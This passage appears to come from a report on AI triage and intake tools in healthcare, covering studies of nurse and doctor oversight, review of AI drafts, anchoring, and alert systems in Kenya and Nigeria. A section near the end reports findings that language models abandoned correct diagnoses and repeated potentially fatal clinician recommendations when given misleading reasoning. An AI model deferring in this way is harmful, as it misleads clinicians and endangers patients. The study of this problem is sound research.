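For possible strokes, the nurses' changes clearly helped. The nurses gave a high enough level to roughly 100 more of the 696 patients with a stroke, a transient ischaemic attack or another emergency, but also rated about 45 more of the other 573 patients too high.

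The nurses' changes made little difference for breathless callers. The program rated 135 of 305 life-threatening cases too low, and after the changes, the number was 140. This may be because a caller can describe a drooping face or slurred speech, whereas anxiety, an infection and a clot in the lung can all sound much the same over the phone. After nurse review, 12% of breathless callers with a low rating had a life-threatening condition.

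The nurse's choice of complaint may matter in the same way as TriageMD's choice of chart. In the stroke study, the nurse had chosen "dizziness" for 17.4% of the patients the program rated low and 2.7% of those it rated high. Much of this difference is probably appropriate, because dizziness often has a harmless cause, but a stroke can also make people dizzy.

The program also makes errors with chest pain. An evaluation cited in *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* found that it gave too low a level to 27% of patients with a heart attack, a closely related condition or another life-threatening event.

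Services may not know how often staff overrule the software. In about 20% of the stroke calls, Erkelens and colleagues couldn't determine the final urgency level from the recording and the computer record. A nurse might promise an ambulance, for example, while the system still showed a visit within three hours. Three GPs had to decide which level the nurse had meant.

The Mayo physicians lowered the level more than three times as often as they raised it, probably because the program is designed to be cautious and had advised immediate care in 11,114 of the calls. Nurses chose which calls to discuss, so the physicians would probably have changed a smaller share of levels if they had reviewed every call. Of the patients whose level they lowered, 32.1% went to one of the health system's emergency departments within 72 hours anyway, and 92.2% of those went home afterwards. This is mildly reassuring,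 but the study didn't count missed diagnoses or deaths.

Emergency department nurses have the patient in front of them. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a US tool that recommends a triage level based partly on heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen. The nurse can accept or reject the recommendation. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) cites a US study in which detection of critical illness rose from 78.8% to 83.1% with an AI triage tool.

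But adding a nurse's judgement doesn't always improve on the software. In a study summarised by epocrates, a model predicted hospital admission with 85.4% accuracy and nurses with 81.6%. Combining the two was no better than the model alone, though predicting admission is a different task from setting urgency. Hong, Crowder and colleagues, in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, describe the effect of such tools on patients' outcomes as poorly defined.

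### Where patients in Portugal went

Staff can overrule an urgency level only for patients who get in touch. If software advises patients directly, someone it wrongly reassures may never contact staff.

Cotte and colleagues followed people who used Ada Health's symptom checker in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. Between November 2023 and October 2024, participants said where they planned to seek care before the assessment and again after reading its results. The app then showed them links to book care, such as a video appointment. The researchers used CUF's records and an emailed survey to find out where people went.

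| Type of care | Planned before the assessment | Actually used |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Emergency care | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Unsure | 13.0% | – |

Only 41% of these 717 people did what they had first planned. More people used emergency care than had planned to (152 compared with 96), although the paper's discussion mentions reduced emergency visits. Some of the increase may have been beneficial. Doctors judged 95 of 132 emergency visits appropriate, and 54 of those 95 patients hadn't planned to go. But the study had no control group, so these patients might have gone without Ada's advice, perhaps because they got worse.

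The most impressive result was for patients who didn't go to the emergency department. CUF doctors who didn't know what Ada had advised judged that 29.8% of these patients originally had an appropriate plan, and that 64.4% ended up acting appropriately. Only 35.3% had an appropriate plan after reading Ada's results but before seeing the booking links. Most of the improvement came after that point, so convenient appointments may explain more of it than the medical advice does.

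Of the 96 people who had planned to seek emergency care, 37 went elsewhere. Doctors could assess 29 of them and thought that 27 hadn't needed the emergency department. The other two had pneumonia and a suspected broken wrist. Ada had advised both to seek emergency care, so the software hadn't kept them away.

Six of the paper's 11 authors worked for Ada Health, and one of them ran the statistical analysis. A CUF team with access to the raw data independently audited the analysis, and the German research ministry paid for the study. The bigger problem is missing data on people who stayed at home. Doctors couldn't judge whether the 50 participants who did so were right, because there were no medical notes to review. Participants also had to share their report with CUF, which people planning to stay at home had little reason to do.

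Of the 16,159 people who completed an assessment, the researchers know where 721 (4.5%) went. Among the app's users as a whole, the share planning to manage at home rose from 13.7% before the assessment to 16.9% after it, though fewer than a third answered the question the second time. Some of those planning to stay at home may have been right to do so and others may have been wrongly reassured, but the researchers can't tell from this study which were which.

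## Checking and correcting the report before anyone relies on it

An intake report is harder to correct than an urgency level, which a nurse can overrule by changing one word or colour. A mistake in the report may be in any sentence, or it may be an omission. Clinics can ask the patient to check the report, have a doctor watch the conversation, build checks into the software, or rely on the clinician to review the draft. These safeguards mostly work better on false statements than on missing information, and researchers have rarely tested any of them on its own.

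### Reading the summary back to the patient

AMIE's read-back in Boston gave patients a chance to correct false statements. But a read-back does little to catch omissions, and patients will also confirm their own honest mistakes.

The wording used to invite patients to check a summary may affect what they add. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulated chat between another version of AMIE and an actor playing a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. AMIE summarised her account and asked whether it had missed anything. She said it hadn't asked about this, but her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which is a sign of bleeding. A plain "Is this correct?" might not have prompted her to mention it.

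The same summary left out the ibuprofen she had said she took for headaches, and she didn't point out the omission. Ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers and make them bleed. The message a doctor later approved told her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but not ibuprofen. The actor also had instructions to raise concerns during the chat, so a real patient might not have mentioned the vomit either.

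AMIE writes the doctor's summary after the chat has ended, so the doctor reads a different text from the one the patient approved. If a false "no pain on exertion" first appears in the doctor's summary, the read-back can't catch it. Showing the patient the finished report would let them catch such errors. It is unknown how many errors the read-back removes, because AMIE used it with every patient in the Boston study, leaving no comparison group.

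### A doctor watching the conversation

Seven internists took turns watching the Boston chats through screen sharing, with their cameras and microphones off, and spoke to each patient afterwards. Brodeur and colleagues report three interventions, two of which show what a supervisor can add.

One supervisor corrected the date of an operation that AMIE had placed in the future. The model may have treated a recent date as a future one because its training data ended in January 2025 and the study began that April. The supervisor could catch the error by knowing the current date, but software that compared the summary with the transcript might have found the same date in both and passed it.

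Another supervisor asked a patient about symptoms that could have meant an emergency. The patient did not have the condition, but the question filled a gap in the history. Read-backs and edits to the summary can't be relied on to fill such gaps. Of these safeguards, live supervision is the most likely to help the woman with angina, because the supervisor can ask her what she is doing when the pain starts.

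Supervisors intervened three times in 100 chats, but this doesn't show what share of errors they catch, because nobody planted errors or counted the ones supervisors missed. Supervisors described the chats as largely self-sustaining and their own role as mostly observing, and people who watch a system that rarely fails may stop watching closely. If a spoken correction doesn't get into the written report, the next doctor will read the original mistake.

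The bigger obstacle is that live supervision takes a doctor's time for the whole chat. In Boston, it also required patients to have a laptop or desktop computer. Vedadi and colleagues describe a less demanding version at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner has 15 minutes to rate each reply from the chatbot Mo and can edit replies or take over. The number of doctors available still limits the number of chats.

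The PreA trial in China randomised patients to use its chatbot alone or with staff support. Visits averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used it alone and 3.17 for those with support, and patients' and doctors' ratings were similar. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* treats this as confirmation that PreA can operate on its own. The result is good evidence that most patients could manage the chatbot without help. But the comparison covered time and ratings, so it doesn't show whether staff support made the reports more accurate.

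### Links to the patient's words

Software can attach each sentence of a summary to the part of the transcript it came from. A doctor who clicks on "symptoms for three months" would then see "about three weeks" in the transcript. "Denies shortness of breath" should have nothing to link to, which would show that it was fabricated.

A link can also reveal a fact the summary left out if it is next to one the summary kept. "Burning chest pain after dinner" would lead back to the woman's sentence about walking the dog uphill after dinner. But the doctor would have to click on a statement that looks reasonable, and the link wouldn't help if the software had never asked what brings on the pain. Links also can't correct a patient who typed the wrong drug name.

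No trial appears to have compared intake reports with and without such links. Vedadi and colleagues used a simpler version that showed the full transcript beside the note. All ten doctors they consulted while designing the screen wanted the transcript there, but its effect is unknown because every reviewer in the study had it. The reviewing doctor did not correct the ibuprofen error, even though the drug was in the transcript on screen.

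### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

PreA listed arguments for and against every diagnosis it suggested. For the woman with angina, a good entry under "against reflux" would be that the pain stops when she stops walking. This could help a doctor reject a wrong suggestion if the history contains the fact that contradicts it. If the software never recorded her pain on the hill, the "against" column will be short and reflux will look better supported than it is.

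In the simulated study, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen. It then counted the supposed absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder, which was a sound inference from a faulty history.

The PreA trial can't show whether the arguments helped, because every PreA report included them. Specialists also spent only 15 seconds on each report, which left little time to weigh the arguments. In the study by Vedadi and colleagues, reviewing doctors often deleted AMIE's reasons for its diagnoses to shorten the note.

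### A second model as a checker

A second language model can compare every summary with its transcript and flag anything that was added, changed or left out. The comparison can't detect a false answer from the patient, and an accurate summary of an incomplete interview will pass.

Vedadi and colleagues had a model grade notes against transcripts, but only as part of the study's evaluation, and the doctors reviewing the notes didn't see the grades. The model mostly ranked AMIE and the human clinicians in the same order as medical raters did, but ranking groups by their average quality is much easier than finding the one wrong sentence in a note. The grader was Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model that produced AMIE's notes, so it may have been prone to some of the same mistakes. A clinic would also have to decide how strict the checker should be. In the test by Fox and colleagues, changing the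 instructions more than tripled the share of notes with errors.

A checker could look for missing questions if it had a list of what the software should have asked. Each scenario in the simulated study came with ten "red flag" items, symptoms or facts that could point to something serious. The grading model checked whether the transcript included a specific question about each, and its results were similar to those of the human raters. An intake tool could run such a check before the chat ended and then ask whatever was missing. But the people who wrote these lists knew the diagnosis. A clinic would have to choose a list based on the patient's complaint, and a list for heartburn might not include a question about exertion.

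*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) shows why reports need to be checked for omissions as well as invented details. Their specially trained model left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated intakes. In a separate test with psychiatrists playing the patients, raters found invented details in only one of 60 consultations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and the simulated patients withheld important facts until the model earned their trust and asked the right questions. Still, a filter that screens only what the software writes would have addressed the rarer problem. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that such filters can't catch a question the model failed to ask, because there is no harmful text to flag.

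### An overseer who never meets the patient

The simulated study uses a stricter version of AMIE, in which no diagnosis or treatment advice should reach the patient until a doctor approves it. This "guardrailed" AMIE takes the history, and a second program screens each reply for advice before the patient sees it. After the chat, AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with the likely diagnosis and next steps. An overseeing doctor can edit both, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

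Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note and a draft message. Twenty doctors with more experience acted as overseers without knowing who had taken the history, and other doctors rated the results.

| Result | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
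|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Red-flag items covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Overseer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

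AMIE did well, but the comparison with clinicians is weak because they had no training in this unusual way of working. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study.

The last row, which matters most for oversight, shows that edits improved the diagnostic part of AMIE's drafts in about four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Raters scored how appropriate the diagnoses were, so an overseer could lower the score without adding a wrong diagnosis, by cutting a reasonable alternative. AMIE's drafts also started with higher scores, which left less room for improvement. Even so, the result poorly supports the assumption that a doctor's review makes a draft safer. Independent raters also thought that overseers had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3%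 of cases.

Overseers seem to have been better at correcting fabrications. Vedadi and colleagues write that overseers did so consistently, though this comes from a qualitative review, not a count. Overseers also added useful warnings. In the coffee-ground vomit case, the overseer told the patient to go to hospital if the vomiting returned before her tests.

An overseer who noticed missing information had no way to ask the patient a quick question. In later interviews, overseers said they wanted other options, such as phoning the patient. The 93.3% approval rate is therefore hard to interpret. Some overseers may have approved a message because it was good, and others because a whole follow-up consultation seemed too much for one missing fact.

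### When a clinician reads over the draft

Most clinics rely on a simpler safeguard, having a clinician read the AI's draft before signing or using it. Some of the clearest figures on what this catches come from a trial in a children's emergency department (Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*). The trial randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge papers assembled from a template or drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 of them, including 58 with AI drafts.

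Clinicians removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support, but caught only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. A wrong expansion is easy to miss because it looks plausible and replaces an abbreviation that was correct. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and either would look natural in a list of past illnesses. Raters judged none of the discrepancies in the final medical records to be seriously consequential, so the clinicians probably didn't miss anything disastrous in this small group.

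Reviewers may miss more errors in intake reports than in discharge papers. A doctor who signs discharge papers has usually examined the patient and may remember that a statement is wrong, but a doctor reading an intake report before the visit can check it only against the transcript or an existing record.

Clinicians had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but a hospital that tracked only edits couldn't tell whether they had reviewed the drafts carefully. A clinician can correct a dose or reformat a note without noticing a wrong diagnosis. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details in scribes' notes, but also turned paragraphs into lists and cut repetition. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians said they wanted notes to look professional, and one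 said that a note "shouldn't read like a transcript".

Editing can also remove true information. The urgent care journal JUCM reports on a Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, with and without AI drafts. On a five-point scale for completeness, the unedited drafts scored 4.34, the edited versions 4.23, and the notes written without AI 4.03. The loss from editing was small, but a doctor who trims an intake report for length could easily cut "when walking the dog" because it sounds like small talk.

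### Why gaps are harder to find than fabrications

A doctor who doubts a statement in the summary can look for its source in the transcript. If the transcript contains nothing about breathlessness, for example, "denies shortness of breath" has no basis. Checking statements this way is tedious, but a summary contains only so many of them.

Nothing in the summary prompts the doctor to look for a missing fact, so the doctor has to think of everything a good history would contain and search for each item. That is much of the work of taking the history again. If the woman mentioned the hill and the summary left it out, a careful reader can find it in the transcript. If the software never asked about it, the reader can at most notice that the question is missing, and somebody still has to ask her.

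General knowledge can sometimes make up for a gap. In the stomach-pain scenario, the nurse practitioner and physician assistant group's plan included avoiding ibuprofen and related painkillers, though the patient hadn't mentioned taking any in that chat. This works when the advice is right for nearly everyone with the suspected disease. It wouldn't help the woman with angina, because a doctor would need the missing fact to suspect her disease.

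Fabrications can also be hard to find, because without the transcript a false denial looks the same as a true one. The evidence that clinicians catch fabrications more easily than omissions is indirect, since the figures from the children's emergency department cover additions and abbreviations but not how many missing facts clinicians restored. A better test would plant fabrications and omissions in the same intake reports and count how many of each the doctors found.

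### What checking costs in time

A doctor reading 240 words a minute would need a little over six minutes to read a 1,500-word intake transcript, about twice the length of the average visit for patients who used PreA alone. Few clinics would adopt automated intake if doctors had to read the full transcript, so doctors will mostly read the summary.

Overseers in the AMIE study took about 60% as long to review a case as doctors in an earlier study took for a full consultation by text. This saves time if the review replaces the consultation. In ordinary intake the doctor still sees the patient, so a review that thorough would add time to the visit. Overseers also took slightly longer over AMIE's cases than over the human clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE's notes were longer. The overseers who were interviewed found the editing mentally demanding.

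Timing studies have had mixed results on whether clinicians edit a draft faster than they write from scratch. In the Korean study, median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32, which leaves little time to compare a note with its source, so some of the saving may have come from not checking. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 eye doctors wrote discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients. Those with AI drafts finished the summaries 59 seconds sooner on average, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost, and their referrals took longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients needed editing and that time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

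If a full check takes too long, a clinic could ask doctors to confirm only the few facts that would be dangerous to miss, such as how exertion affects a patient's chest pain. This takes seconds, but the clinic has to decide in advance which facts to confirm, and the chest pain check has to include patients who report "heartburn".

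## Changing when and how the doctor sees the suggestions

A clinic can control when doctors see each intake report instead of asking them to check every one. A doctor who hasn't yet seen the list of suggested diagnoses can't anchor on it. But hiding the list delays correct suggestions and doesn't restore facts that the intake missed. No trial seems to have compared showing doctors real intake reports earlier or later, so the evidence comes from written cases and from software that comments on a clinician's own work.

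### Four ways to show one report

Suppose the software has no information about the hill, so its report on the woman with angina describes "burning chest pain after dinner for three weeks" and lists reflux, gastritis and gallstones as possible causes.

In Boston and in the PreA trial, doctors saw the full report first. Her doctor would read the history and the list, ask about late meals and antacids, hear answers that fit reflux, and diagnose it.

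A clinic could instead show the list only after the doctor has read the history and questioned and examined the patient. Without "reflux" on the screen, the doctor may be more likely to go through the dangerous causes of chest pain and ask about exertion. But the history still includes "after dinner", which suggests a stomach problem, so the doctor may think of reflux anyway.

A stricter version keeps the list locked until the doctor has typed a diagnosis. A doctor who typed "angina" then has a reason to question a list headed by reflux, but one who typed "reflux" will find the list agrees and may feel surer, even though the diagnosis and the list are based on the same incomplete history.

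The software could also wait until the doctor has questioned the patient and typed a diagnosis, then show an alert only if that diagnosis conflicts with its own list. If the doctor types "reflux", no alert appears and the patient goes home with an acid blocker. If the doctor has asked about exertion and types "angina", an alert may appear because the software has only the intake history. The doctor knows that exertion brings on the patient's symptoms and can dismiss the alert.

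The last three workflows leave the doctor freer to ask about exertion, but none of them prompts the doctor to do so. They also have a drawback when the software is right. Suppose the patient did mention the hill, the list puts angina first, and the doctor would have thought of reflux without the list.

| Workflow | Extra time | How the doctor could lose the correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Full report first | None beyond reading it | By overlooking or rejecting it |
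| History first, list later | A second look at the screen | By never opening the list, or opening it after she has left |
| Doctor's diagnosis first | Typing a diagnosis and comparing it with the list | By defending "reflux" once it is on the screen |
| Silent unless it disagrees | None without an alert, but each alert interrupts | By dismissing the alert, or because the clinic allows alerts only for more obvious errors |

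### Does it matter who goes first?

In the Japanese vignette trial, interns followed the list most and mostly read it before thinking of their own diagnoses, but the trial did not assign that order. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) did assign the order in *From tool to teammate*. They gave 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, up to six written cases in an hour. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both.

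Twenty-seven doctors could see the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, read its response, and kept or revised their answers. Graders scored the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

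| Source of the answer | Cases scored | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 146 | 75% | – |
| The same doctors after seeing the AI's analysis | 146 | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 108 | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% | – |

Doctors scored higher with the AI than with ordinary references, whether they or the AI went first. Scores were three points higher when the AI went first. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points, and the confidence interval runs from about two points in favour of the doctor going first to nearly eight in favour of the AI going first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

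This is evidence against a simple rule that doctors should always think first. However, the AI alone scored 12 points higher than the doctors did without it, so anchoring on its advice, or even copying it, would usually have raised a doctor's score. The reason to hide the list is that the advice may be wrong, and Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors or report separately on cases where the AI was wrong. The written cases also included the history, examination and test results, so an early suggestion couldn't stop a doctor from asking a patient a question.

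Answering first didn't fully protect the doctors from changing their answers for the worse either. After they read the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of the 12 may reflect second thoughts unrelated to the AI, but a clinic shouldn't assume that doctors will keep a correct answer once they have written it down.

Doctors took about a minute longer per case when they went first. That difference could be due to chance, though it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. These were hard cases that took more than ten minutes each, so the delay in an ordinary visit might be much shorter. But even 30 extra seconds would be hard to spare in hospitals as busy as those in the PreA trial.

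### The AI can anchor on the doctor

Asking the doctor to go first can make the AI's second opinion less independent. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's lists with doctors' first answers in a sample of 58 cases, half from the group where the doctor went first and half from the group where the AI did. When the AI had read the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, even though it had been instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's. When the AI went first, its list included all three diagnoses from a doctor in the other group on the same case only 3% of the time. The comparison was planned after the trial and covers only two of its six distinct cases, but the gap is very large.

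A larger simulation by some of the same researchers had similar results. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for 21 versions in all, on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version diagnosed a case alone, then again after reading a clinician's reasoning. That reasoning included the right diagnosis in one condition, while in another it omitted the right diagnosis and recommended steps that could delay care or harm the patient.

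After reading the misleading reasoning, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and the fall was significant for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting was essentially unaffected. Good reasoning raised the average by 20.4 points, but that figure overstates the models' ability, since they could score by repeating the clinician's list.

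GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the recommendations that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. A doctor who read its answer would see their own mistake repeated as if it were an independent opinion.

Arguing with the software doesn't reliably help. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning did so in only 6% to 7% of cases, but when it was wrong, it accepted a correct argument only about 27% of the time. Newer models have since appeared, so these rates may be out of date, but the trade-off between accepting good corrections and resisting bad ones could remain.

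Adding a sentence telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way, and it kept the benefit of good reasoning. Lopez and colleagues also suggest that, with models that conform easily, clinicians should get the model's answer before entering their own.

A clinic can follow that advice and still ask doctors to commit first, because the software can write its list before the doctor sees it. Automated intake usually works in that order already. The clinic could store the list, let the doctor see the patient and type a diagnosis, and then show the two side by side. Neither would have influenced the other, though errors in the patient's account could still affect both. The list would no longer be independent if the software rewrote it after processing the doctor's notes.

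### Writing the plan first in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a doctor-first order with real patients, but with community health workers who had a three-year diploma in place of doctors. At two clinics in Kano, 21 health workers saw 660 patients in early 2025. After each consultation, the health worker wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments on it and could revise it. A physician then saw the same patient, made a separate plan and provided the treatment, so the model's advice did not affect patients' care.

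In response to the comments, the health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of notes, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. But when the physicians later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which, they saw little or no improvement.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. On tests and prescriptions, its recommendations were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as toward it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Writing their own plan first let them compare it with the advice, but didn't give them the knowledge to tell good advice from bad. Fully trained doctors might do better. The physicians' plans could also be wrong, although the physicians had examined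 the patients.

Missing information explains part of the result. The model's advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

The study also shows why researchers should be careful about how they measure success. Academic physicians who read only the written notes preferred the revised plans, while the physicians who had met the patients mostly didn't. A note can become more complete and consistent without becoming more accurate about the patient, and someone who reads only the note can't find a symptom that nobody wrote down.

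### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on software that interrupts only when it finds a problem comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, looks for mistakes in what the clinician has typed, so the clinician has already met the patient when the first comment appears. Unlike automated intake, it never questions the patient.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which GPT-4o reviews the record so far each time a clinician finishes a field, such as the history or diagnosis. The clinician sees a green tick if GPT-4o flags no concerns and a yellow bell if there is advice, which they may open or ignore. A red alert marks a possible safety problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

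Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. A clinic that shows an intake tool's list at the end of a visit could have the same problem.

Penda also had to decide how serious a gap in the history should be to trigger a red alert. Early versions produced too many of these alerts. The requests were reasonable, but acting on them all would have changed clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the standard. A clinic that wants software to catch missing information would face the same choice, because a reminder to ask about exertion is useful only if staff haven't learned to click past reminders.

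Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. The study covers 39,849 visits, and outside physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 without knowing who had used AI Consult. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

At first, clinicians mostly left the problems behind red alerts uncorrected. About 35% to 40% of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, much the same as among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then fixed technical delays, coached staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group. Before this campaign, the drop in diagnostic errors was only 6.4% and not significant. The 16% drop therefore reflects the software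 and the management effort together.

Clinicians could still be wrong when the tool raised no concern. Raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. Both figures are rough, because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, employed some of the authors and selected the raters. The raters also saw only notes, a method that gave a more favourable result in Nigeria.

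A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care, and the trial randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Treatment failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, missed diagnoses and unplanned emergency care.

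After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That range includes both a worthwhile benefit and a slight harm. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and an effect that large now looks unlikely. Reviewers rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool higher, but the reviewers also relied on the record.

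The trial also shows that underuse of correct alerts was a bigger problem at Penda than obedience to wrong ones. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Since so few alerts were bad, the clinician must have ignored or only partly followed good advice in most of those cases.

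Individual alerts can still matter. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had flagged a problem in a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The trial was too small to measure how often the tool prevents such rare, serious harm.

An intake company couldn't assume the same results, because AI Consult works from a clinician's notes, which include examination findings and the answers to follow-up questions. If the woman's doctor types "worse when walking uphill" beside a diagnosis of reflux, a tool like this could flag the conflict. But if the doctor never asks, the notes will lack the same fact whose absence caused the intake software's error. The tool might prompt the doctor for it, but Penda had to cut back on that sort of alert.

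### Training and warnings

The evidence that training physicians prevents errors is poor. In the planted-error trial in Pakistan, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did much worse when the recommendations were flawed. The course may have prevented a larger drop, but it wasn't enough to protect them from the errors.

The Nigerian health workers had also learned to treat the model's comments as possibly flawed and to adopt only those they agreed with, but they still barely filtered the comments. Clinicians can't tell from a general warning that AI makes mistakes which reports contain one. A clinician who takes the warning seriously may distrust good and bad suggestions alike, and so make fewer commission errors but more omission errors.

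Specific cues are more promising, since the case-by-case reliability ratings in the follow-up trial did raise scores. But they help only if they identify the cases where the software is likely to be wrong, and ChatGPT Health's stated confidence barely predicted its errors.

Penda's coaching changed behaviour more visibly than any of these warnings, perhaps because it used real cases and continued for weeks. But it trained clinicians to act on alerts more often, which helps when the alerts are mostly right. Nobody has shown that similar coaching would help doctors reject a convincing but wrong intake report.

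### Making people think before they accept advice

Software can also force a pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment cited by Everett and colleagues, compared several ways of doing this. Its 199 participants were members of the public, not clinicians, and they made decisions about food. Some had to make a decision before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

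These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a clinic that chose its software based on staff preference might choose the less safe version.

User satisfaction was a poor guide in the medical studies too. The health workers in Nigeria overwhelmingly found the model's comments helpful, though the physicians who saw the same patients found little improvement. Nearly all the doctors in Everett's trial said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses, although some of their answers got worse.

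Making clinicians acknowledge an alert doesn't ensure that they think about it. Penda's clinicians had to acknowledge every red alert, but in the first weeks they left almost as many problems uncorrected as colleagues who never saw one. Typing a diagnosis before seeing the intake tool's list takes more thought, but a busy doctor can get around this requirement too by entering a symptom like "chest pain" to unlock the screen. A clinic could require the step only for complaints where a mistake is dangerous, which would limit the annoyance and delay. No trial seems to have tested this in automated intake.

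### What European and US rules ask for

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Article 14, on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, requires companies to supply such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, override its output, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the stand-alone uses. Intake software that counts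 as a medical device and needs an outside assessment would probably fall under the later date. A tool that only writes summaries may not be high-risk.

The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff in AI. Companies and the organisations using their AI systems previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. This change may matter less for patient safety than it sounds, because the evidence that training prevents errors is weak.

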